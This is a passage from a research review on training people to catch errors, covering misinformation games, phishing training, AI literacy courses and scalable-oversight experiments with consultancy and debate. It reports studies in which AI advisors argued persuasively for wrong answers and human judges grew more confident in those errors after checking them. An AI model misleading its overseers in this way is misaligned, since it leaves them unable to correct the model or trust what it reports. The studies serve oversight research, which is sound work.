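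They also added feedback exercises to the public versions of the games. Seabrooke and colleagues report effects in standard deviations for three of these surveys, both on discrimination and on readiness to call news false.

| | Change in discrimination | Change in readiness to call news false |
|---|---|---|
| *Bad News* alone | −0.05 | 0.35 |
| *Bad News* with feedback, same survey | 0.06 | 0.16 |
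| *Bad News* with feedback, second survey | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| *Bad News* with feedback, third survey | 0.19 | −0.10 |

Players with feedback became much less suspicious of news in general than those without it, but only slightly better at telling true from false. This fits Leder and colleagues' finding that feedback in the public games mainly improved accuracy on real news. With feedback, a player who wrongly doubts a true post finds out immediately and can correct for it. These surveys compared people who played at different times rather than randomly assigned groups, so other differences between the players may have contributed.

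Feedback doesn't always work, though. Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke (2023), in *Effects of Inductive Learning and Gamification on News Veracity Discernment*, had people sort true and fake headlines and told them immediately whether each answer was right. Other participants played *Bad News* or did no training. All 282 then rated new headlines, and there was very strong statistical evidence that the groups did equally well.

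The same kind of practice has taught people to distinguish species of butterflies and the work of different painters. Butterflies of one species look alike, but fake headlines may have little in common except being false. Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues took their fake headlines from many places on the internet, whereas the false posts in Leder and colleagues' experiments illustrated the techniques that the game teaches. Practice probably helps only when there is a visible difference to learn, so it is less likely to help overseers catch subtle errors. They might still learn where an advisor tends to go wrong, such as in quotations that suit the client suspiciously well.

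### Two meta-analyses that disagree

Two recent meta-analyses used signal detection theory to try to settle the argument over inoculation, but they reached opposite conclusions. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both games and videos helped people tell misinformation from reliable information without making them more suspicious in general.

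*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* pooled 30 experiments, with 30,530 participants in total, that tested a wider range of training. In this analysis, inoculation and media literacy lessons made people more likely to call news false but no better at telling false news from true.

The second analysis had far less data on inoculation. According to its supplement, only 729 people in the main analysis and 2,711 in an extended one had received inoculation alone. The second analysis also found no benefit from feedback, but that result is very weak evidence because it rests on 57 people.

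Stafford notes in *Helping people spot misinformation* that the 33 experiments in the first analysis all come from one extended research group, which includes the inventors of the games. If the group's false posts have unrealistic telltale signs, every experiment will share the flaw, and running more of them won't correct it. Stafford also points to an independent experiment from 2024 in which people became more sceptical but no better at telling true from false information. Even so, the new analysis moved Stafford back towards thinking that inoculation works.

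Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, were working on a third meta-analysis in June 2025 and said it was not yet clear whether training people to spot misinformation helps them tell true from false or just makes them more sceptical. Independent studies are a better guide to what an employer could expect than studies by the training's inventors, and they mostly find that it makes people more suspicious. It may still make people slightly better at telling true from false, especially when the fakes have recognisable features.

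*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 articles covering 194,438 participants and found that people made more mistakes about true news than about false news. Training that makes them more suspicious adds to their more common mistake. Overseers of AI can trust it too much or too little, depending on the task, so a trainer should find out which before teaching them to doubt more.

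In *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions*, paying people, with no teaching, made them better at telling true news from false without changing their readiness to object. The result covers 1,246 people who were paid, and it suggests that some people already have this ability but don't usually try hard enough.

### Fake phishing emails at work

A phishing email tricks people into clicking a harmful link or typing their password into a fake website. Many employers send imitation phishing emails to their staff and show a training page to anyone who falls for one.

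*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) analysed an eight-month trial with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The organisation randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training page or to a control group, who saw only an error message when they clicked a simulated phishing link.

On average, trained employees fell for the phishing emails 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained employees. The content of the email mattered far more. Whether or not they had been trained, about 2% of employees fell for a request to reset their Outlook password, and about 31% fell for a supposed change to the vacation policy. The compulsory annual security course didn't help, since employees who had just completed it did no better than those who had taken it months before.

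More than half of the visits to a training page lasted less than 10 seconds, and employees finished only 24% of the sessions. Those who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of falling for a later phishing email than those who started one and gave up. Ho and colleagues think this is only partly because careful people are more likely to finish exercises, since people who finished a page of plain text did no better afterwards. Each additional text page completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing again, perhaps because only people who keep failing ever see several pages.

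Earlier field experiments were similarly discouraging. Ho and colleagues describe a 15-month trial with 14,000 employees in which trained people did worse than untrained ones, and another trial that found no significant difference. Laboratory studies have had much more positive results, but their volunteers had set aside time to learn, and in one study they spent 15 minutes on the training. A course that worked on volunteers may not work as well on busy staff who close the page.

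Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tried to find out which part of phishing training makes it effective. Their partner company sent three fake emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees in nine randomly assigned groups. After entering login details on a fake website, some employees saw a training page at once, and others got one later. Another group received a warning email about repeated failures but no lesson. The control group never learned that they had failed. The table covers people who fell for at least one email.

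| After a failure | People | Fell for two emails | Fell for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page at once | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Training page later | 146 | 13.7% | 0.0% |
| Warning email only | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |

The warning worked as well as the training page. People who got the warning clicked on fewer links than people who got the training page, but the two groups were equally likely to go on to enter their details. Lain and colleagues conclude that the training helps by reminding people of the threat, not by teaching them anything. In interviews, even people who had failed repeatedly said the material contained nothing new or useful. Compulsory training after a second failure made no significant difference.

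The percentages in the table represent few people. The control group's 7.9% is ten people, compared with one in the group that saw the training page immediately and two in the group that got the warning. The trial also lasted only six weeks, so it can't show whether reminders still work after people have received them for a year.

If people fall for phishing mostly because they aren't paying attention, a reminder is a sensible remedy, because many phishing emails contain something odd that a careful reader would notice. An occasional warning that the advisor makes mistakes might similarly help overseers catch careless errors, such as a date that contradicts the previous paragraph. It would help much less with the invented quotation in the *Lacey* brief, because rereading the quotation doesn't reveal the problem and someone has to look it up.

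### The genuine emails that nobody counts

Both phishing trials measured failure by whether people fell for fake emails. The results therefore show that people detected more fake emails, but not whether they also mistook more real emails for fake ones.

Even a small rise in the number of genuine emails ignored could matter. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an employee gets one phishing email and 200 genuine emails with links each month. Training that cuts failures by 1.7 percentage points prevents about one failure every five years. If it also makes the employee ignore an extra 1% of the genuine emails, they miss two a month, or nearly 120 for each failure prevented. The training may still be worthwhile, because one stolen password can give criminals access to a whole hospital's systems.

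The usual phishing exercise also corrects people for trusting fake messages but not for doubting real ones. Every example is fake, and only people who fall for one get feedback. Nobody tells an employee who deleted a real message from the payroll office that it was real. In Leder and colleagues' exercise, a quarter of the posts were true, and people who doubted them learned immediately that they were true. This may be why their players came to trust true posts more, while people who only played *Bad News* tended to trust everything less.

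The more successful exercises had people practise the task they would be tested on, with both true and false examples, and gave them immediate feedback. The games that reduced confirmation bias in Sellier and colleagues' research also combined practice with personal feedback. Even together, these features don't guarantee success. Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues' headline training had all three and failed, and hospital staff practised in their own inboxes but skipped the lesson. None of these trials varied the mix of true and false examples, so the case for including both rests on comparing quite different studies.

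### Noticing an error and saying so

An employee who doesn't click on a phishing email may have recognised it or may never have opened it. As Lain and colleagues point out, only a report to the security team shows for certain that the person noticed. A report also lets the team warn everybody else. The company they studied already had a button for reporting suspicious emails and promised some employees a box of chocolates for using it correctly. The researchers found no observable benefit from the reward.

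Silence can be dangerous in a cockpit or an operating theatre. A first officer may suspect that the captain has misheard an instruction, or a nurse may think a dose looks ten times too high, and say nothing because the other person is senior. Training in speaking up teaches junior staff to state a concern clearly and to repeat it if the senior colleague brushes it aside, but it can't help with an error that nobody has noticed.

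Training overseers to voice more of their doubts has a different effect from training them to have more doubts. Suppose the overseer from the earlier example, who doubts 31% of wrong outputs and 7% of right ones, mentions a random half of those doubts. In 1,000 outputs with 50 errors, they catch about eight errors and raise about 32 false alarms. If training gets them to mention every doubt, both figures double. Each additional catch brings about four more false alarms, compared with 12 when the same overseer lowers their criterion from 1 to 0. Measured d' rises from about 0.8 to 1, even though the overseer has the same doubts as before.

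People probably keep quiet mostly about their weaker doubts. Getting them to voice those doubts too lowers their criterion for speaking up, which leads to more false alarms. A fair test of a course in speaking up therefore needs some scenes in which the senior colleague is right.

An overseer who reviews AI outputs alone does not have to contradict a superior to reject one, so reluctance to speak up may not be the main problem. It could be if rejecting an output means explaining the delay to a manager, or asking for permission, as the Allegheny County hotline workers sometimes had to. Speaking up is also not enough if nobody acts on it, as happened with the Israeli border sentries' warnings before October 2023.

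To find out whether overseers are missing errors or noticing them and staying silent, an organisation could ask them to record their doubts privately for a few weeks, then compare the notes with the objections they raised. If the notes mention errors that nobody reported, training people to speak up could help. If the errors aren't in the notes either, the overseers need to get better at noticing them.

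## Training people who use AI advice

A course in AI literacy is an obvious way to help overseers notice more errors. It explains how a system works, where it goes wrong and how to check its output. Few such courses teach people to argue against the AI, but they aim to make people harder to mislead. Employers could also try something cheaper, such as a warning, or let people learn from experience which advice to trust.

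### Doctors who had taken the course

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases, but only for a randomly chosen half of the doctors.

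Markers who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the reasoning as well as the diagnosis. Doctors given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given advice with the planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 20. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with the planted errors.

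These averages include three cases where both groups had sound advice. If the two sets of cases were equally hard, and both groups did equally well when the advice was sound, doctors who had wrong advice still made the right first choice about 62% of the time. Some may have spotted the error, and others may never have opened the recommendation.

The trial shows that trained doctors remain vulnerable to wrong advice, but it can't show what effect the course had, because there was no untrained group. Untrained doctors might also have scored 73%, or they might have scored 50%. There was also no group working without AI. Correct advice probably raised the other group's scores, so part of the gap between the groups may reflect the benefit of good advice rather than the harm from bad advice.

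A related trial with 60 doctors, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, also trained everyone. Lahore University of Management Sciences has planned a follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which will give doctors a baseline accuracy figure and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. It was recruiting 50 participants in March 2026.

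Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on AI's abilities and limits. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did, so they seem to have noticed that it had changed their minds without knowing whether it had helped. This study had no untrained group either.

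### Courses with an untrained comparison group

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned final-year high school students either to a control group or to read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly. The students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

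Students adopted the wrong recommendations 52.1% of the time, and the text didn't significantly reduce this. According to a summary of the trial, Puppart and Aru acknowledge that the text may also have made readers reject more of the right recommendations. That would be worse than the usual effect of a lower criterion, because readers would reject more good advice without rejecting more bad advice.

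A workshop that included practice had more encouraging results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. In a two-hour workshop, pupils predicted whether a prompt would get a satisfactory answer from an AI, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, they worked on six science problems, each with a suggested prompt. Three of the prompts left out important information.

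Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% for pupils who hadn't. They also accepted slightly fewer of the good ones, 74.4% against 79.2%. Their average d' was 0.53, against 0.28 for the others, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15). The clearest difference was that, after accepting a poor prompt, pupils from the workshop asked the AI a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Clerc and colleagues think the workshop did less to help pupils notice problems than to make them act on the ones they noticed, which is also the aim of a course in speaking up.

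The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to their timetables, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The d' scores also measure how well pupils judged prompts, whereas an overseer has to judge answers.

Training can also help people judge their own performance without helping them judge advice. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed data from several earlier experiments, including one in which 249 people, some of whom took a tutorial, answered logic questions with an AI's help. Among those who had misjudged their own performance, the tutorial cut the average misjudgment by about a third. But when the AI's advice was wrong, the tutorial changed people's accuracy by an estimated −1 percentage point, with a confidence interval from −9 to 6.

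### Three warnings about AI error

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments to test warnings, which take only a few seconds to read. Participants imagined they were doctors diagnosing a made-up disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture showed a mix of dark and light cells, and the more common colour determined the right diagnosis. An AI recommended a diagnosis for 60 pictures. It was always wrong when the cells were split 60 to 40 in favour of one particular colour, and always right otherwise.

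In the first experiment, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, a second read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. In the second and third experiments, one group read that AI can reduce human error but can also be biased and make mistakes. The comparison group read only that AI can reduce human error.

The table shows how often people rejected the wrong advice and how often they rejected right advice. The rates for right advice come from pictures with a 60 to 40 split in the other direction, which are the fairest comparison. Vicente and Matute report the error rates, and the d' values are calculated from them.

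| Experiment and message | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 20% wrong | 87% | 7% | 2.6 |
| 1: 80% correct | 80% | 6% | 2.4 |
| 1: no accuracy figure | 71% | 5% | 2.2 |
| 2: general warning | 83% | 6% | 2.5 |
| 2: no warning | 70% | 6% | 2.1 |
| 3: general warning | 68% | 5% | 2.1 |
| 3: no warning | 65% | 3% | 2.3 |

The warnings in the first two experiments appear to have improved sensitivity, since people rejected more wrong advice but hardly any more right advice. But the effect is fragile. In the first experiment, people who read "20% wrong" did significantly better than those given no figure, but only in the second half of the AI's wrong recommendations, and results didn't differ significantly between the two ways of stating the AI's accuracy. The third experiment repeated the general warning from the second and found no significant benefit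 while the AI was giving advice.

In that experiment, people who worked without AI misdiagnosed only 4% of the pictures that the AI got wrong, while people who had the AI and the warning misdiagnosed 32%. After the researchers switched the AI off, people who had used it without a warning still made significantly more of its mistakes than people who had never used it. People who had read the warning did not make significantly more of them, but the difference between the warned and unwarned groups wasn't significant either.

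The low rate of false alarms offers only limited reassurance, because the task was so easy. Anyone who doubted the AI could look at the picture and see which colour was more common, so they usually reached the right answer. A doctor who doubts a correct but unusual diagnosis can't check it so quickly and may well reject the diagnosis.

People also followed the AI despite knowing that it made mistakes. In the first experiment, those who read nothing about its accuracy estimated afterwards that 22% of its recommendations were wrong, when 17% were. Their estimate was closer than that of either other group, yet they accepted more wrong advice than the other groups did.

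### Saying where the AI goes wrong

Other research on general warnings is less favourable. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on whether people notice false information from AI. In one, a note that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how readily medical students took its diagnostic advice. In another, measures that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of specific AI-generated falsehoods.

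More specific information about an AI's weaknesses looks more promising. The review describes an experiment on three kinds of task in which people who read descriptions of where the AI tended to fail were better at detecting its errors and relied on it more appropriately. Blanchard and colleagues caution that there is still little evidence of this kind.

An example shows why the difference could be large. Suppose an advisor makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, and 30 of them are among the 100 outputs that involve converting units. An overseer who can't spot errors in individual outputs, and has read only that the advisor makes mistakes, might reject 100 outputs at random. They would catch about five errors and raise about 95 false alarms, for a d' of zero. If they knew about the unit conversions and rejected those 100 outputs instead, they would catch 30 errors and raise 70 false alarms. Their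 d' would be about 1.7, although they still couldn't tell a wrong conversion from a right one.

Better still, they could recalculate those 100 conversions and reject only the wrong ones. But this approach requires somebody to find out where the advisor fails, and to do so again after every upgrade. The overseer may also stop looking for the other 20 errors.

### Learning from an advisor's record

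Overseers who work with an advisor for long enough might discover its weaknesses for themselves. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to discount an AI that is much worse than any an employer would knowingly buy. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an AI. The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for and let it make false claims. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others.

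The third experiment used the hardest test of persuasion. In the fifth conversation, the AI always argued for the wrong answer to the question that the participant had got right with the most confidence. Some participants, chosen at random, had learned the correct answer after each of the earlier conversations. The table shows how many people switched to the wrong answer in the fifth conversation.

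| The AI's first four answers | Had learned the correct answers | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, people were no better at resisting an AI that had been wrong every time. The gap between 48% and 38% could be chance, but learning would have produced a gap in the opposite direction. With feedback, people became much harder to mislead after the AI had given four wrong answers.

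The top row of the table matters more for a capable advisor. Participants had been 95% sure, on average, of their answer to the fifth question, but two-thirds of those who had seen the AI proved right four times gave up that answer when the AI made its first error. They had learned from feedback that the AI was reliable, which made the error more persuasive. Accurate feedback on an excellent advisor may therefore make an overseer less likely to catch its next mistake.

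Feedback mostly changed how much people trusted the AI overall. In the first experiment, everyone got feedback, and the final question was one the participant had been unsure about. The AI persuaded 76% of people when it argued for the right answer and 82% when it argued for the wrong one, so they showed no ability to tell when it was wrong. The instructions had told participants that the advisor might be wrong and that they should think critically. The second experiment was the same but without feedback. In that experiment, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 89% of people on the final question.

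People used AI advice better when they knew something about the question. Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that an AI was about 1 percentage point more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong if the person had been 50% sure of their own answer, and about 17 points more persuasive if they had been 90% sure. Teaching overseers the subject might therefore protect them more than teaching them scepticism, although the experiments didn't test teaching.

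Fluent arguments may make it harder to tell good advice from bad. In the fourth experiment, participants had either a human advisor or OpenAI's GPT-5. On the final question, human advisors persuaded 65% of people when they were right and 33% when they were wrong, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. The d', which measures how well people distinguished right advice from wrong, was about 0.8 with human advisors and 0.4 with GPT-5. This difference wasn't statistically significant.

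### Why overseers seldom learn the right answer

Jones and colleagues point out that people usually ask an AI about things they don't already know, so they have trouble noticing its errors. The consequences of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear, and by then many other things will have affected the outcome. Some questions, such as what would have happened if a company had chosen a different strategy, never get a definite answer.

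A capable advisor adds two more problems. First, its errors are rare. Someone who reviews 20 outputs a day from an advisor that is right 99% of the time will meet about one error in a five-day week. If they catch a third of the errors and nobody finds the others, they will learn of one about every three weeks.

The errors that overseers notice are ones they already know how to catch. When they miss a subtle error, they count that output as further evidence that the advisor is reliable, so more experience of this kind can make them more trusting without making them more skilled.

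An organisation can supply the missing feedback by having experts thoroughly check a random sample of outputs, including ones that overseers accepted. If the advisor is very accurate, though, the sample would have to be large to contain many errors. Planting errors takes much less work, but overseers may learn to spot only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

### Resisting bad advice and losing good advice

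People who get used to following a good advisor can also keep following it after its advice gets worse. Liu's reanalysis includes a chess experiment in which the AI's suggestions were good 80% of the time for the first 20 trials and then, for some participants, only 20% of the time. Just before the change, those participants' final moves were good 70% of the time. This fell to 21% in the next five trials and recovered only to 33% in the five after that. The moves they chose before seeing the AI's suggestion hadn't got noticeably worse, so the loss came from following the AI.

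Liu calls this kind of test a stress test because it measures how well people perform when the AI gets worse. Someone who ignored the AI completely would get top marks, so Liu recommends also measuring performance when the advice is right. In two of the reanalysed experiments, for example, the AI was wrong on only five of 24 judgments. In one, 244 people made judgments about art, and in the other, 223 professionals with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology made judgments in their field.

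| | Art | Dermatology |
|---|---|---|
| Right before seeing wrong advice | 51% | 51% |
| Right after seeing it | 34% | 44% |
| Corrected their own error when the AI was right | 31% | 10% |
| Gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong | 33% | 15% |

In the art task, people who did better on the five judgments with wrong advice tended to do worse on the 19 with right advice (correlation −0.42, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.31). This suggests that people differed mainly in how readily they rejected advice of any kind. If they had differed mainly in how well they could tell good advice from bad, those who did well with one kind should also have done well with the other.

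The link was weaker in dermatology, possibly because the professionals changed their minds so rarely that their final accuracy depended mostly on their own skill. They lost less accuracy to wrong advice than people in the art task did, but they also missed nine out of ten chances to let the AI correct them.

The last two rows of the table are averages of each participant's own rate. They suggest that neither group was more likely to change its mind when the AI was right than when it was wrong. Each task had only five wrong recommendations, so this result may reflect those five cases more than people's judgment in general. But it is a reason for caution in judging a course by how well its graduates resist bad advice, since the dermatology professionals would have scored best on that measure.

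### A trial that nobody seems to have run

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to practise arguing against an AI advisor and then measured how often they rejected its wrong answers and its right ones. Puppart and Aru's trial comes closest, but their students only read a text. The pupils in Clerc and colleagues' study did practise criticising an AI, but they were not randomly assigned to do so, and their d' scores were not based on the AI's answers.

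A good trial would recruit people who already do the work, such as lawyers who check AI-written briefs, and randomly assign them to three groups. To practise dissent, the first group would write one or two objections to each practice brief, look for evidence that could settle them, decide whether to accept the brief and then learn whether it was sound. The second group would judge the same briefs and get the same feedback, but without writing objections. Comparing these two groups would show whether writing objections adds anything to practice with feedback, which has sometimes helped people detect false news. The third group would get only a short warning, because in the phishing trial a warning email worked about as well as a lesson.

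A few weeks later, everyone would review 100 new outputs with their usual tools and sources. Experts should check every output in full beforehand, and the errors should be ones that a current model really made. Some of the correct outputs should look surprising, as in Peh and colleagues' test. Participants shouldn't know how many errors to expect. They should state their confidence in each decision so that the researchers can check for rationalised deference.

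Such a trial would need only about 80 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in d' of 0.3. This assumes that untrained reviewers have an average d' of 1 and a c of 1, that their true d' varies with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that ten of the 100 outputs are wrong. If the false alarm rate stayed at 7%, a rise of that size would increase the detection rate from 31% to 42%. With five errors in the 100 outputs, each group would need about 110 people.

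Even five errors in 100 is more than many deployed systems make. The researchers should therefore report detection and false alarm rates separately, so that an employer can calculate how many missed errors and false alarms to expect with an advisor of any accuracy. They should also test participants' knowledge of the subject beforehand, since the effect of the training may depend on it. A second test six months later, using whatever model had replaced the original advisor, would show whether the training still helped once the advisor made different mistakes.

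## Experiments with human judges of stronger AI systems

Teaching overseers to doubt an AI assumes that they could catch its errors if they looked harder. AI safety researchers have studied people who may be unable to, because the AI knows more about the subject than they do. The researchers call this problem scalable oversight and the overseer a judge. In the experiments below, judges questioned an AI, researched its answer or read the case against it, and reported their confidence before and afterwards. The experiments didn't test training in dissent, but their results can show whether a challenge leads to rationalised deference.

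### One advisor or two

In consultancy, a single AI argues for one of two answers and the judge can usually ask it questions. Researchers assign the answer, which is wrong about half the time. In open consultancy, the AI picks the answer itself, as an ordinary advisor does, so it argues for the wrong one only when it makes a mistake. In debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and the judge decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, on the premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

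Both debaters argue for assigned positions, much like the AI devil's advocates that designers have added to decision aids. But in a debate each answer has an advocate, so the judge has no obvious reason to discount one debater more than the other for playing a role.

A judge who always believes the AI will be right only 50% of the time in consultancy, which makes consultancy an easy method to beat. In open consultancy, the same judge will be right as often as the AI is, so an AI that is right 75% of the time gives a judge accuracy of 75%.

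### Reading the case for both answers

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used open consultancy in two studies, reported in *Confirmation bias*. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, one on contract law, one on evidence law, one on medicine and one on the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI's first answer was right on exactly three of the four.

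Everyone first did a tutorial, which took a median of 18 minutes and taught them to cross-examine the AI. It suggested asking about specific facts, putting each option as a separate true-or-false question, and resetting the conversation so that the AI couldn't stay consistent with an earlier mistake. For each question, participants gave a probability for each answer, talked with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and then gave new probabilities. Half of them also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation, which is a way of considering the opposite without having to think of the arguments oneself. (The paper is inconsistent about whether GPT-3.5 or the stronger GPT-4 wrote them.)

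Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after the conversation. If they had accepted the AI's first answer every time, they would have been right 75% of the time.

Participants overcame a wrong first answer in 72 of 192 cases, or 38%. The overall accuracy implies that they missed the right answer in about 18% of the cases where the AI had given it first. These rates give a d' and a c of about 0.6 each, but the AI helped in some of the 72 cases. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants drew out contradictions or pieced together the answer from several replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions may not work on a model that is wrong but consistent.

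| | Read both arguments | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Movement towards the AI's first answer (log-odds) | 1.07 | 1.60 |
| Right after the conversation | 73% | 69% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.376 | 0.329 |

A shift of 1.07 in log-odds takes someone from 50% to about 74%, while a shift of 1.60 takes them to about 83%. People who read both arguments therefore deferred less. They were also more accurate when the AI's first answer was wrong, with no clear loss of accuracy when it was right.

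This looks like better sensitivity, but the evidence is thin. The gain came from an exploratory analysis of one question per person. Overall accuracy was 73% compared with 69%, a difference of only about 15 answers out of 384 in each group, which wasn't significant. The most direct test was of whether reading both arguments made people more selective, so that they moved towards right answers much more than towards wrong ones. The effect wasn't significant (p = 0.48). Recchia and colleagues describe a similar experiment with weak AI models as judges, in which debate helped when the stronger model was wrong and hurt when it was right, which would be a change in readiness to object rather than in sensitivity.

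People who read both arguments had a worse Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the probabilities people give and what turns out to be true. This may not count against the method, because the other group was more confident in an AI that was usually right, and that confidence improves the score even if it comes from blind trust.

Some participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus, which made no significant difference. To earn it, they had to question the AI so well that GPT-3.5 became at least 10 percentage points more accurate on similar questions when it imitated their conversations. Nobody earned the bonus, though one person came very close.

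### Twenty minutes of research

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time, better pay and internet access. They hired 106 freelancers who had done well on a short version of the task, and each answered 48 questions over several weeks. GPT-4 wrote a detailed answer to each question and was right 75% of the time. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

Participants gave a probability before seeing GPT-4's answer, another after reading it and a third after about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools. One question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". According to GPT-4's answer, which went through the options phrase by phrase, one used the word for crying and the other the word for screaming. Half the participants also saw a list GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, with things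 to look up such as the exact meaning of each word.

The list didn't help, since people who had it were right 73% of the time and people who didn't were right 74% of the time. Experts thought only about 40% of GPT-4's suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

On average, doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they learned something. The same happened in a second wave, in which participants earned $15 for every right answer.

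This is the most direct evidence for rationalised deference. Participants had to determine whether the AI was right, and they had sources, time and, in the second wave, a good financial incentive to do it well. They still finished more confident in its mistakes. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. Some of the 67 people in the first wave may have been especially prone to this, because anyone who finished early had instructions to spend the remaining time verifying particular claims in GPT-4's answer. People in the second wave did not get that instruction, and their confidence in wrong answers still rose.

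### Could the extra confidence be reasonable?

A careful researcher will become more confident in some wrong answers, because subtle errors often appear among true statements. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an advisor is right 75% of the time, and that research supports 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, and contradicts the rest. The researcher's confidence in an answer should rise from 75% to 78% if research supports it, and fall to 43% if research contradicts it. Confidence will rise slightly for four-fifths of the wrong answers, but average confidence in the wrong answers should fall from 75% to 71%, because the drops are much larger than the rises.

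The same holds for any other numbers. People who start with the right probabilities and weigh evidence correctly can't, in the long run, become more confident on average in wrong answers. The rise in the experiment therefore suggests that participants made a mistake, but not necessarily confirmation bias.

Participants may have trusted GPT-4 too little at first. Anyone who gave its answers a 65% chance of being right after reading them, when 75% was warranted, had good reason to become more confident in all of them. Internet searches could also have misled participants, because a non-expert who looks up a point of surgery may find pages that seem to favour the wrong option, whatever the AI has said.

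Researchers could test these explanations by randomly assigning some people to do the research before they see the AI's answer. The closest comparison in this study is a separate group of ten people who did the research without ever seeing GPT-4's answers. They were right 73% of the time, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied far more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. The scores of people who saw the answers clustered just below GPT-4's own 75%, which would be expected if they mostly ended up agreeing with it. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, and the researchers didn't assign them at random.

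Participants could check GPT-4's answers by searching for whatever they liked, and many may have looked for support rather than for arguments against the answers. An instruction to look for one good reason why GPT-4 was wrong might have worked better, but no participant received one.

### Knowing something the AI doesn't

An earlier experiment was much more encouraging. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues had people answer difficult exam and reading-comprehension questions with help from a language model. The people and the model together did better than either alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that strategies for cross-examining the model had helped, and Recchia and colleagues based their tutorial partly on those strategies.

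Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that longer conversations were associated with worse answers on the exam questions. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. They found no such pattern for the reading questions.

The reanalysis suggests that people may have simply answered the exam questions they knew and accepted the AI's answers to the rest. Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time and a person knows the answers to a fifth of the questions, which are no easier or harder for the AI than the others. The person will be right on that fifth and on three-quarters of the remaining questions, or 80% in total, and so will beat the AI without judging any of its arguments.

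Longer conversations may also be associated with wrong answers because hard questions take longer, so the reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy. If they did, their advantage will shrink as AI systems learn more. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, the same person would raise the combined accuracy only to 99.2%, and would add nothing if the AI already knew everything they did.

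### Debates about COVID-19 and supersonic aircraft

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) compared debate with consultancy. Its 68 judges assessed claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Half of the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of those views. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the consultant and both debaters, and had relevant sources to cite. Judges gave an answer before and after three rounds of argument, during which they could ask questions.

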